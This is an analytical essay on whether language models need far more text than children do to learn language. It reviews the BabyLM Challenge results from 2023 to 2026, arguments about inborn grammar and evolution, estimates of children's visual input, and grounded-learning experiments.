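Models did most of their learning of the grammar that minimal pairs test by 100 million words, less than five times what an average Denver child has heard by age five. This evidence does not support the claim that they need thousands of times a child's input to learn that grammar. A smaller gap remains, because models trained on 100 million words are still less accurate than adults and fail on some constructions. The studies also do not show that a model with a child's input knows grammar as well as a child does, because none of them gave the sentences to children, and choosing the better of two sentences is easier than speaking. Different tests are needed to find out whether such a model generalises as a child does.

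Facts are different because no learner can know a stranger's birthplace without coming across it somewhere. GPT-3 holds a stock of such facts that no child or well-read adult has. Part of its 225 billion words of training text went toward acquiring them, and counting that part as inefficiency at learning language is misleading. A person would have to read far more than a lifetime's 400 million words to learn the same facts.

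The critics' case is strongest for everyday knowledge. Children know that a tall jug won't fit in a low cupboard, and Boykis's daughter could tell that a wave in a film was friendly. Models' scores on tests of this kind kept rising as their training text grew into the billions of words, and models trained on home recordings learned nothing measurable about it. Flexible reasoning probably fits this pattern too, but the evidence is thinner because SuperGLUE mixes reasoning with knowledge and vocabulary, and Zhang and colleagues could not fully explain which of these produced the late gains.

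The amount of text GPT-3 needed to follow new instructions is harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on labelled examples before testing them on SuperGLUE, and the studies of child-sized corpora tested sentence choice and word similarity. OpenAI tested instructions and examples in the prompt, but all of the models it tested had trained on 300 billion tokens.

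## The BabyLM challenge to train models on a child's quantity of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests premise 2 directly by limiting a model's training text to 100 million or 10 million words. Its organisers, who include Linzen, let entrants change almost everything else. The first edition ran in 2023 and the fourth in 2026.

A success in this contest is stronger evidence about premise 2 than a failure. A single model that learns English grammar from 100 million words is enough to show that a learner doesn't need billions. If every entry fails at something, that may only be because nobody has found the right method yet.

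### What the models read

The organisers assembled a training corpus for 2023 and changed its mixture of texts for later editions. Entrants with the smaller word limit got a sample of about a tenth of the corpus. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the later mixture.

| Source | 2023 (millions of words) | 2025 (millions of words) |
|---|---|---|
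| Speech to young children (CHILDES) | 4 | 29 |
| Film and television subtitles | 31 | 20 |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10 | none |
| Recorded British conversation | 8 | 8 |
| American telephone conversations | 1 | 1 |
| Children's books and stories | 9 | 26 |
| Other books | 9 | none |
| Wikipedia | 10 | none |
| Wikipedia in simplified English | 15 | 15 |

Warstadt and colleagues classed 56% of the 2023 corpus as speech and about 40% as written for children or suitable for them. Most of the speech is film dialogue, and only about one in 23 of the corpus's words comes from conversations with small children. The organisers thought that fewer than 10 million words of these conversations were available. By the same measure, about 70% of the 2025 corpus suits children, but much of that is storybooks and simplified encyclopedia articles, and toddlers hear little of either.

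From 2024, entrants could bring their own text if they kept to the word limit.

### How the organisers test the models

The tests have changed from year to year, but they have always included BLiMP, the usual minimal-pair test, and tasks from GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE.

| Test | What it measures | An item of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | "The dogs bark" should be more probable than "the dogs barks" |
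| BLiMP supplement | Questions, dialogue and word meaning | If one speaker asks "Can I …?", the answer should start with "You", not "I" |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE | Language understanding | Does "the man is not sleeping" follow from "the man is awake"? |
| MSGS | Which generalisation a model prefers | "A big dog barked", after training that fits two different rules |
| EWoK | Everyday knowledge | A piano is in front of Ali and she turns left, so it is now on her right |
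| Entity tracking | Keeping track of changes | What is in box 2 after somebody moves the apple there from box 1? |
| COMPS | Applying a category's properties to a new member | If a "wug" is a kind of dog, then a wug can bark |
| Invented words | Word endings, compared with people's choices | Is the past tense of "veed" "veeded", "ved" or "vode"? |

MSGS, used in 2023, is the closest of these to Linzen's complaint about inductive bias. Researchers fine-tune the model to classify sentences, using examples where a grammatical rule and a superficial rule always give the same label. For example, every sentence labeled 1 contains both an adjective and the word "the" ("the big dog barked"), and every sentence labeled 0 contains neither ("a dog barked"). They then test it on sentences where the rules disagree, such as "a big dog barked" and "the dog barked". A model that always follows the grammatical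 rule scores 1, and one that always follows the superficial rule scores −1. Earlier work had found that models like RoBERTa needed more than a billion words of pretraining to score above zero.

GLUE also requires fine-tuning. The organisers first tried putting the task and a few examples into the prompt, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, but the small models they had trained for comparison often did no better than chance. So a BabyLM score on GLUE reflects both the pretraining text and the labelled examples used for fine-tuning, which the 2025 organisers capped at 10,000 per task. BLiMP needs no extra training, since the model only has to give one sentence a higher probability than another.

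In 2023 the organisers also removed test items containing words that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word corpus. Each year they have kept some tests secret until shortly before the deadline, so that entrants can't tune their models to them.

### 2023: many passes over the same text

Thirty-one teams entered 162 models. Of these, 118 used the 10-million-word budget, 24 used 100 million words, and 20 were in a third track that allowed unlimited non-linguistic data, such as images or music, on top of 100 million words.

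ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both text-only tracks. Like BERT and RoBERTa, it learns by predicting hidden words. It started from an existing design, LTG-BERT, that combined several published improvements to the transformer, including one that represents a word's identity separately from its position. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one below. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all the earlier layers:

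input to layer n = α₁·(output of layer 1) + … + αₙ₋₁·(output of layer n − 1)

Each layer has its own weights α, which are learned along with the rest of the network. A high layer can therefore use a low layer's output directly. Charpentier and Samuel's comparisons suggest that this change helped only a little and that most of the success came from the LTG-BERT design.

The organisers ran the same tests on two much larger models. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, had trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words, which is 15,000 times the BabyLM limit.

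| Model | Words of text | BLiMP (%) | BLiMP supplement (%) | GLUE | MSGS (−1 to 1) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | about 1.5 trillion | 84 | 75 | 84 | 0.26 | 71 |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion | 87 | 76 | 79 | 0.24 | 70 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 85 | 77 | 78 | 0.47 | 74 |
| Best baseline (OPT-125M) | 100 million | 75 | 68 | 70 | 0.13 | 60 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80 | 67 | 74 | 0.29 | 66 |
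| Best baseline (OPT-125M) | 10 million | 63 | 53 | 62 | 0.10 | 50 |

The best entries were about 3 percentage points below people on BLiMP. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning designs outperformed models trained on trillions of words, which is true of the overall score. But ELC-BERT's 3-point lead over Llama 2 depends on MSGS, which made up a fifth of the total, so the difference of 0.21 on that test added about 4 points. The GLUE comparison is also uneven, because ELC-BERT was fine-tuned while Llama 2 was given examples in the prompt.

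ELC-BERT also reread its text far more than expected, going through the 100-million-word corpus more than 450 times and the smaller corpus more than 2,000 times. It therefore processed at least 44 billion words in the larger track, about a fifth of what GPT-3 processed, although GPT-3 had about 1,800 times as much distinct text.

The training method for Contextualizer, the winner of the third track, cut the corpus into chunks and joined chunks from different places. It repeated this 40 times, so that each chunk appeared in a different context every time. This produced as many training examples as a corpus of 4 billion words, and the model did better than one trained on the same examples 40 times. It scored 86% on BLiMP and 0.58 on MSGS, the highest MSGS score in the contest.

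### 2024: one network that learns in two ways

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) covers 31 submissions. The organisers dropped MSGS, added EWoK, and replaced the third track with one for models that learn from text and images. Charpentier and Samuel won both text tracks again, this time with GPT-BERT.

The name describes the method. BERT's predictions are better informed than GPT-3's because it sees the text on both sides, but it predicts only the small share of tokens that are hidden from it, while GPT-3 predicts every one. GPT-BERT trains a single network on both tasks:

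1. For some of the text, the network sees only what comes before each token and predicts the next one, as GPT-3 does.
2. For the rest, training hides some of the tokens and the network predicts them from everything that remains visible.
3. An ordinary BERT gives its prediction at the hidden token's own position, while GPT-3 gives its prediction one position earlier. GPT-BERT moves the BERT-style prediction one position earlier too, so both tasks have the same form and can share all the weights.

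After training, the model can work in either way. GPT-BERT did better than the other approaches, but scores on EWoK stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give.

The organisers also found a strong relationship between each entry's average score and the computation used to train it. This complicates the contest's results as evidence about data efficiency, because entrants were partly making up for limited text with more computation. The correlation doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from computation itself, since teams with more computers can also try more settings.

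### 2025: a limit on rereading

The organisers responded by limiting how many words a model could process, including repeats. The limit was 100 million for the 10-million-word track and 1 billion for the others, usually enough for ten passes through the training data. In 2023 they had defended rereading by citing evidence that the brain replays memories. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, accept that replay could matter but call hundreds of repetitions of every sentence implausible for a child. The organisers did not limit computation, partly because some estimates suggest a child has more of it available than any entrant uses.

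This edition drew 32 models from 15 teams. Besides the finished model, teams now had to submit copies saved during training so that the organisers could follow its progress. New tests measured "human-likeness", for example whether people take longer to read words that a model rates as improbable, and whether the model learns words in the order children do. Each track could have one winner for accuracy and another for human-likeness.

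| Track and model | Accuracy tests | Human-likeness tests |
|---|---|---|
| **100 million words** | | |
| Simple Diffusion (accuracy winner) | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| CLASS-IT (human-likeness winner) | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, mostly hidden-word training | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, mostly next-word training | 60.2 | 26.5 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| **10 million words** | | |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (accuracy winner) | 58.3 | 8.4 |
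| MoEP (human-likeness winner) | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, equal mixture | 57.3 | 13.4 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 49.1 | 19.8 |

Simple Diffusion is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts missing. AMLM-Hard-Decay hides the tokens that are currently hardest for the model to predict, so each pass concentrates on what it has not learned. CLASS-IT is a small model trained further on instructions and responses. MoEP divides its network into modules, or "experts", and its human-likeness score came largely from the test of word-learning order.

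In the larger track, no contest entry beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit. The smaller track produced improvements, though the accuracy winner's margin was one point. The link between computation and scores, strong in 2024, had mostly disappeared in the two text tracks. Charpentier and colleagues also found that some models in the 100-million-word and teacher tracks scored about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though every entry scored below both Llama and people on GLUE. A good grammar score therefore did not require hundreds of passes over the training data.

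### 2026 and languages other than English

The organisers scheduled the 2026 workshop for 24–29 October in Budapest, and until then the available results come from the public leaderboard. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), an entrant's paper, counted 127 entries for the 10-million-word budget, though one team can submit many. The paper's model design scored higher on BLiMP in this track than the official GPT-2 baseline, which scored 65%. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reached 71% with about a tenth of GPT-2's parameters, close to the 72% of a GPT-BERT baseline.

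All three scored below the 80% that ELC-BERT reached in 2023 after training on 10 million words. The comparison is rough because the corpus and the selection of test items have changed since then. ELC-BERT also trained on its text about 200 times as often as the rules now allow.

Everyday knowledge has improved least. With 10 million words, GPT-2 and both versions of GPT-BERT scored between 49% and 51% on EWoK, which is about chance. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reports a best score of 59.5% with 100 million words, achieved by its own model. It also reports a negative correlation on word learning for the GPT-2 baseline, which tended to learn late the words that children learn early.

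The main change in 2026 was a multilingual track. Until then, almost all the evidence about child-sized training had come from English, so the methods might have suited English in particular. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) had collected text in 45 languages, aiming for the equivalent of 100 million English words in each. Entrants in the new track have 100 million words to divide as they like between English, Dutch and Chinese. The same content takes about 5% more bytes (units of computer storage) in Dutch than in English and about 1% fewer in Chinese, so the organisers adjust the word counts to account for this.

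Early results suggest that models can reach similar grammar scores in languages other than English. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best leaderboard scores at the time were 80.8% for English with about 100 million words, 81.7% for Dutch with 50 million and 78.6% for Chinese with 50 million. Its own French model scored 86.0%. Models reached roughly the same level in Chinese as in English, although the languages are unrelated and use different scripts. The French score doesn't show that French is easier to learn, because each language has its own set of minimal pairs and one set may be easier than another. The paper also warns against translated tests, after finding that differences in word frequency had distorted a translated version of the BLiMP supplement.

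*Language Exposure Matters* (2026) compared 31 models trained on different mixtures of the three languages. Increasing the share of English from a third to 70% raised the average score on English tests without fine-tuning from 55.5 to 56.9 and lowered the Dutch average from 55.0 to 53.8. Doubling the amount of text in a language therefore made little difference at this scale.

### Methods inspired by childhood

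Many entrants tried to make training more like a child's development. The most popular method was curriculum learning, which orders the text from easy to hard. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried it. They ranked sentences by length, grammatical complexity or how common their words were, or they enlarged the vocabulary gradually. Most found no consistent improvement. One team systematically tested many kinds of curriculum and found none that helped across the tests, and the organisers gave it an award for a useful negative result. Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in 2025, and other methods again did better. In the English-heavy mixtures of 2026, *Language Exposure Matters* found that ordered training scored 0.1 to 0.7 points lower than mixed training, averaged across all three languages.

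A participant in the 2024 edition gave a more favourable account in *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), an article in the neuroscience publication The Transmitter. It suggests that taking some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning, and that recombining data helps make up for having less of it. The second claim fits Contextualizer's result, but the first is hard to reconcile with the curriculum results unless it refers to other methods.

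Adding images has not helped either. In the image track, half of the 100 million words came from captions to 2.9 million pictures. No entry beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the tests that involve pictures, where the baselines scored above 49. On the language tests, those baselines scored about the same as the text-only GPT-2. The organisers supplied preprocessed images, and one 2025 paper argued that this limited what models could learn from them. The results are therefore better evidence about these particular designs than about whether seeing helps a learner.

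In 2025 the organisers also let models learn from a teacher. In each of the baseline's 20 rounds, a GPT-2 continued passages of text and a Llama model corrected the grammar and coherence of its continuations. The GPT-2 then trained on the corrected versions and learned to prefer them to its own. The winning entry, BLM, used Llama to score the student model's stories for coherence, readability and creativity, and trained the student to raise those scores. BLM got 54.4 on the accuracy tests and 20.8 on human-likeness, barely above the baseline's 54.1 and 20.4. A GPT-2 without a teacher scored higher on accuracy, at 55.4, but lower on human-likeness, at 17.1.

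For 2026 the organisers closed the separate tracks for images and teachers and allowed both in the ordinary tracks. Choshen and colleagues explain that too few teams had entered them, no image entry had beaten the baselines, and no entry with a teacher had beaten the best text-only entries.

### Whether grammar needs billions of words

BabyLM is strong evidence that neural networks in general don't need billions of words to learn the grammar that BLiMP measures. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, matched Llama 2 with one 15,000th of the text, and some 2025 models came close to a large Llama after about ten passes through their training text. But OPT-125M, which learns by predicting the next token as GPT-3 does, scored 75% on BLiMP with 100 million words, ten points below ELC-BERT. GPT-3 may therefore have needed far more text than a child because of the way OpenAI trained it.

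BLiMP may be too easy a test to support this. Llama 2 scored no higher than ELC-BERT despite its enormous corpus, so the test may not detect whatever else Llama 2 has learned about grammar. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that BLiMP might not measure human competence accurately, but they argue that linguists designed minimal pairs to reveal knowledge of grammar and that the high scores reflect real generalisations. The MSGS result supports them, since ELC-BERT generalised by grammatical rules rather than superficial ones more often than either of the large models did. Wilcox et al. conclude that models can learn robust generalisations from a human-sized corpus, though not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for people.

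The 100-million-word budget is also large for a comparison with a young child. When trained on 10 million words, which is closer to a toddler's total, ELC-BERT scored 5 points lower on BLiMP, even after 2,000 passes through the data.

The BabyLM tests mostly leave out conversation. The BLiMP supplement tests whether models choose the right pronoun, but that is only a small part of holding a conversation. A prize-winning 2025 paper tested whether models recognise replies that are irrelevant, give too little information, or otherwise break the usual expectations of conversation. Models improved with more text, but those trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

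BabyLM's strongest support for premise 2 comes from in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues tried again in 2025 to replace fine-tuning with instructions in the prompt, and concluded that in-context learning does not develop reliably with so little data. They cite research finding that the parts of a network that copy patterns from earlier in the prompt form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is roughly 2 to 4 billion words, and the contest now allows at most 1 billion, including repeats. But the research counted tokens processed, not distinct text, so it leaves open whether a model could develop the ability by rereading a child-sized corpus many more times.

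## What a child has besides words

Premise 3 of the argument is that the comparison between GPT-3 and a child is like for like. GPT-3 had only its training text and the design of its network. A child has a brain shaped by evolution, sees and touches the things people are talking about, and can reply. If any of these gives a child something that GPT-3 had to learn from text, the data gap makes GPT-3 look like a worse learner than it was.

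Some differences favour GPT-3. Its text came already divided into words, while a baby hears a continuous stream of sound and has to work out where words begin and end. The child's advantages would also have to be very large to explain much of the data gap, since GPT-3 trained on hundreds or thousands of times as many words as a child hears.

### Inborn grammar

The best-known argument that children start with some grammar built in is the poverty of the stimulus, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. English yes/no questions are the standard example. A child hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?", and at least two rules would turn the statement into the question:

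- the word-order rule: move the first "is" to the front;
- the structure rule: move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

For a sentence this short, both rules give the same question. They differ on "The dog that is barking is hungry". The word-order rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no English speaker says. The structure rule produces "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" To apply the structure rule, a child has to treat "the dog that is barking" as a single unit.

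Most questions that young children hear are short and fit both the word-order rule and the structure rule. Chomsky and his followers hold that the longer questions that would rule out the word-order rule are rare. Children still settle on the structure rule, so something other than the data must make them prefer it, and these linguists conclude that the preference is inborn. Neural networks given the same kind of problem with the word "not" learned the wrong rule.

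*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews the objections to the poverty of the stimulus argument. Some linguists deny that children's input is so poor, and estimates of how much speech an infant hears range from one hour to 3,300 hours a year, depending on what counts. The argument also establishes less than its supporters sometimes want, because a preference for grouping things into units might be inborn without being specific to language.

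In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that for many families of languages, no learner who hears only correct sentences is guaranteed to settle on the right grammar eventually. Suppose the language could be any finite list of sentences or one particular infinite language. A learner who always picks the smallest list that fits will never arrive at the infinite language, and one who jumps to the infinite language will never discover the mistake if the true language is a finite list. Some writers have treated the theorem as mathematical proof of the nativist view, but Millière regards it as a poor model of real language learning. It requires success on every language in the family, whatever order the sentences come in, while a child needs only to do well on the kind of speech people produce.

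Experiments with networks have given mixed results. Millière lists ten studies that tested what models can learn from a child-sized amount of data. He marks only one as negative, a 2023 study of yes/no questions by Yedetore and others. Mueller and Linzen had more success the same year when they pretrained transformers on various kinds of text, fine-tuned them to turn statements into questions, and checked which rule the models applied to new types of sentence. Pretraining on 5 million words of simple language, such as speech to children, produced a stronger preference for the structure rule than pretraining on up to a billion words of Wikipedia or web pages. A learner can therefore get something like the right preference from a modest amount of suitable data, though these models were also fine-tuned on sentence pairs, which no child receives in that form.

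Transformers also learn some patterns more easily than others. Kallini and others (2024) trained GPT-2 models on English and on versions of it with scrambled word order, and the models learned ordinary English best. This is partly to be expected, since a randomly shuffled sentence is harder for any learner to predict. But the result counts against the claim that these networks would learn any pattern equally well, natural or not.

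If the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is right, premise 3 is false, because the child has a large hidden advantage. Someone who believes in inborn grammar can agree that comparing word counts is unfair and still say that GPT-3 lacks what makes human learning human, but they can't use the word counts as evidence for that.

### Evolution as pretraining

A broader version of the same reply, which doesn't depend on grammar, is that evolution did much of a person's pretraining before birth. Evolution selected nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as one trial. On this view, childhood learning is closer to fine-tuning, and it would be a mistake to count a child's words from birth but GPT-3's from an untrained start.

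Whatever evolution learned has to reach the child mainly through the genome, and the genome is small. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes.

Only part of the genome concerns the brain. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes if each is stored in two bytes, about 470 times as much as the genome. The brain has roughly 150 trillion connections between neurons, or 25,000 for every bit of the genome. The genome therefore can't specify each connection, as a file of trained weights specifies each weight. It has to contain instructions for growing a brain that will learn, which makes it more like the design of GPT-3's network and training procedure than like the trained weights.

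A child can't be born knowing much about any particular language. A baby learns whatever language the people around it speak, so the vocabulary of English has to come from experience.

But 750 megabytes is plenty for general principles, and a principle that takes up little space can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Recording a preference between the word-order rule and the structure rule takes a single bit. If the kind of question that decides between them appeared once in every million words, a learner born with the right preference would need to hear about a million fewer words. The size of the genome therefore limits how many facts a child can be born with, but it is a poor guide to how much innate knowledge can reduce the data a child needs.

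A 2026 LessWrong post about the data efficiency of people and neural networks makes the related complaint that answering "evolution" doesn't settle the question, because we would still need to know what evolved and how it closes the gap. The writer considers inborn preferences about structure, a different learning method, and inborn drives such as curiosity, which would direct children towards experiences they can learn from. All of these could fit in a genome. Nobody has measured how many words any of them saves, so the claim that evolution accounts for most of the gap is a guess, though not an unreasonable one for general rules.

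### What the eyes take in

The reply from the senses comes with numbers. Its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, of New York University, who was also at Meta when he gave the calculation in a Harvard lecture. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, estimated how much data reaches a child's brain through the eyes by age four:

2 million optic-nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds an hour ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

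or 1.15 petabytes. A large language model of the time, he said, had trained on 10 trillion tokens. At two bytes each, that is 20 terabytes, about a fiftieth of what the child had seen. LeCun's conclusion was about much more than language. He thinks most human knowledge is non-verbal and that systems trained on text alone can't reach human-level intelligence.

GPT-3's training text was much smaller than the corpus in LeCun's example. At two bytes a token, its 300 billion tokens come to 600 gigabytes. By his figures, a four-year-old has seen 1,900 times as much data, and a baby would see more than GPT-3 was trained on in a little over eight hours awake. That is a reason to be careful about interpreting the comparison.

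The LessWrong post corrects LeCun's estimate in two places. Researchers studying nerve cells in guinea-pig eyes estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million fibres, or 10 bits a second for each fibre. LeCun had assumed 10 bytes, which is 80 bits. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the writer counts the second eye as adding 20%, not 100%. The result is about 12 million bits a second, which over 200 million waking seconds up to age twelve adds up to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes.

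LeCun has since lowered his figure to 1 byte a second per fibre, which he used in slides from September 2025 (LeCun, 2025) and again in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April 2026. He has also raised his estimate of the text behind a typical language model to 90 terabytes. He once claimed that a four-year-old had seen 50 times more data than a language model, but now claims only that the child has seen more.

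| Estimate | Age | Visual data (terabytes) | Multiple of GPT-3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | 4 | 1,150 | 1,900 |
| LeCun, 2025 and 2026 | 4 | 115 | 190 |
| LessWrong post, cut down to age four | 4 | 86 | 140 |
| LessWrong post | 12 | 300 | 500 |

Even the lowest estimate of a child's sensory input is more data than GPT-3 was trained on. If bytes were what mattered, GPT-3 would be the one that learned from very little. Unlike many newer models, GPT-3 trained only on text, so there are no images to add to its total.

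These numbers are much less certain than the word counts. A paper mentioned in the discussion of the post puts the input from all the senses at a billion bits a second, about 80 times the post's figure for vision. Most of what the eyes send is also repetition, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Text is repetitive too. The writer estimates that a token stored in 16 bits carries only about 4 bits of information, which would make the child's advantage over GPT-3 even larger. But nobody knows how much twelve years of visual input would shrink without the repetition, and the post doesn't account for repetition over long periods.

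The larger difficulty is that a byte of vision and a byte of text carry information about different things. Looking at the world will not teach a child that English speakers call dogs "dogs", or which "is" moves to the front of a question, but it might well teach the child that a tall jug won't fit in a low cupboard. Models were still improving on that sort of everyday knowledge after billions of words, so the senses could plausibly explain a good part of the gap there. They are much less likely to explain the gap in grammar.

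Linzen doubts that non-linguistic input could make up for so large a difference in words. GPT-3 was trained on 225 billion words, and a twelve-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds. For the senses to make up the whole difference, each waking second would have to teach a child as much as 1,100 words of text, which take more than four minutes to read at a normal pace. That is hard to believe, but the calculation assumes that GPT-3 needed every word it was trained on.

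### Learning language without sight

The byte count seems much less relevant to language in the case of people who have been blind from birth. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, points out that they are basically as capable as sighted people, except where sight itself matters, and says the same of deafblind people. He estimates from memory that vision supplies more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain, though he warns that the calculation is controversial. He takes the example of blind people as evidence against explaining human intelligence mainly by the abundance of sensory data.

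If Byrnes's percentage is about right, a blind twelve-year-old has received at most around 3 terabytes of data, compared with 300 for a sighted one. Losing 99% of the data would barely affect a child's ability to learn a language, so the amount can hardly be what makes the difference, even though 3 terabytes may still be several times the size of GPT-3's text.

The evidence from deafblind people is harder to use. Many could see or hear for some years before losing those senses, and those who never could may need intensive teaching through touch. Byrnes makes a general observation about blind and deafblind people without citing studies, but blind people undoubtedly learn to speak fluently.

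A blind child still has touch, movement, smell and the company of other people, so the example is consistent with the weaker claim that a learner needs some contact with the things words refer to. OpenAI's researchers had this kind of contact in mind when they suggested grounding as a remedy for GPT-3's inefficiency. If a small amount is enough, the senses give a child a connection between words and the world, and it is a mistake to measure that connection in petabytes.

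### A model trained on one child's view

Linzen wanted researchers to settle the matter by training models on pictures and words together. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, using video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video they used included 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, or 225,000 tokens of language. The recordings cover about 1% of the child's waking hours over that period. GPT-3 trained on more than a million times as many tokens.

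The model contains two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other turns an utterance into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that the lists are similar when the frame and the utterance occurred together and dissimilar when they did not. The model has no built-in knowledge of objects or grammar, and it learns that "ball" goes with balls only because people tend to say the word when a ball is in view. The word and the object don't always occur together, since adults often talk about things that are out of sight.

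The researchers tested the model much as psychologists test infants. They gave it a word and four pictures, and it chose the picture whose list of numbers was most similar to the word's. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. One test used 22 concepts in frames from the child's own recordings. Another used 64 kinds of object photographed on a white background, a format the model had never seen.

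| Model | Child's own surroundings (%) | New pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, with frames and utterances paired at random | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Same model, with an untrained vision network | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| Vong and colleagues' model | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples | 81.6 | 90.7 |

On images from the child's own surroundings, the model scored within about 5 percentage points of CLIP, which was trained on vastly more data. Scrambling the pairs of frames and utterances reduced its accuracy to chance, so it had learned by matching words with what was in view. Vong and colleagues conclude that 10 to 100 natural examples are enough to learn many early words. The model did badly on "hand" because adults mostly used the word while the child was playing with sand, so it associated the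 word with sand.

The model did worse on the new pictures. It scored above chance on 58 of the 64 objects but above 50% on only 16, while CLIP was nearly perfect. CLIP had trained on similar pictures, which inflates its score. Still, the result suggests that CLIP's extra data helped it recognise objects outside their usual setting, which small children do well.

Brenden Lake, who led the study, told Scientific American that developers now give models more data than the models need to generalise usefully. The experiment supports his claim only for learning to link common nouns to objects. It has no bearing on most of what GPT-3 does, because the experiment's model never produces a sentence, and verbs and abstract words are hard to learn from still frames. The model also had help that infants lack, since it learned from transcripts, which mark where each word begins, and went through the recordings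 many times.

The study also doesn't show how many fewer words a learner needs if it can also see, because nobody trained a text-only model for comparison. Wang, Vong and others (2023), a group that included some of the same researchers, came closer to measuring this by training networks on transcripts of the speech that one child heard and then adding the matching pictures. According to Millière's summary, the pictures slightly improved the prediction of words, mostly concrete nouns, and changed little else about what the networks learned. The BabyLM image tracks, which used far more text, found no benefit from adding images.

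Later work has made more progress with transcripts than with pictures. Qin and others (2024) trained six kinds of network separately on the speech heard by each of three children. The networks learned to tell nouns from verbs and animals from clothes about as well as networks trained on larger collections from many children. Feng, Tan and Frank's 2026 study of head-camera recordings also used only the speech. These results show that one child's input contains a good deal of usable structure, but not what seeing adds to it.

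With present methods, adding pictures only slightly reduces the amount of language a model needs, possibly because the methods use pictures badly. A child also moves around, picks things up and looks at what interests it, which no model in these experiments could do. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their model benefited indirectly from this, because the child's attention determined where the camera pointed.

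### Someone to talk to

Children also differ from GPT-3 in that people talk with them. The usual evidence that this matters comes from hearing children of deaf parents. According to case studies, some who heard speech mainly from television or radio did not learn ordinary spoken English that way, but progressed quickly once adults began talking with them. When deaf parents sign to a hearing child, the child learns sign language, so the child's capacity for language is intact.

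A television doesn't talk about what the child is looking at, wait for an answer, or try simpler words when the child is confused, which could explain why toddlers learn less from it than from a parent. If those things matter, a word in a conversation teaches a toddler more than the same word in a broadcast, and the two shouldn't be counted equally. GPT-3's training text was more like a broadcast, since none of it responded to the model.

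However, the evidence that children need conversation comes from only a few case studies, and a child who hears little conversation at home may be missing other things too. Tsimane infants learn to talk even though adults rarely address them, which makes it hard to claim that children need a great deal of direct conversation. These infants do hear people nearby talking about things that are happening in front of them. Perhaps a little conversation is essential and more brings small gains, but researchers have not established how much children need.

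Interaction could save data in another way. One commenter discussing the LessWrong post observes that people mostly learn from the results of their own actions, so they can look for information they lack and get feedback on their mistakes. A child who asks "What's that?" gets a word when it is most useful. GPT-3 had no influence over what came next in its training, so it might have read the word "dog" millions of times, long after further examples had stopped teaching it anything about dogs.

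Feedback on grammar is a weaker candidate for explaining why children need less data. Millière lists immediate correction among the advantages children have over language models, but researchers have long disputed how often parents correct a child's grammar and whether children take any notice. BabyLM's 2025 experiments with a teacher model crudely imitated conversation and produced almost no improvement. The student models could not ask questions, so the part of interaction most likely to save data is still largely untested.

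Toddlers apparently can't become fluent from speech that nobody addresses to them, such as speech on television, but GPT-3 became fluent from text that nobody addressed to it. Whatever the explanation, this is a sign that the two learn differently, regardless of how much input each one gets.

### How much is left to explain

ELC-BERT learned most of the grammar that BLiMP tests from 100 million words, without inborn grammar, vision or conversation. For that kind of grammar, most of these explanations therefore don't have to account for the full 2,250-fold gap between GPT-3's training text and the BabyLM budget. They have to account only for what remains: ELC-BERT's text was four or five times what a five-year-old has heard, the model went over it more than once, and models still get some constructions wrong. Inborn preferences could quite easily explain a remainder of that size, and conversation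 might too, but no experiment has yet separated the two.

For everyday knowledge the gap is much larger. Sensory experience probably explains much of it, and inborn expectations about objects may contribute. But this is an inference from what text leaves out. Experiments that added pictures to child-sized text have not shown the large drop in the amount of text needed that this explanation predicts, and blind people's competence suggests that children don't need sight for most of what they get from the world.

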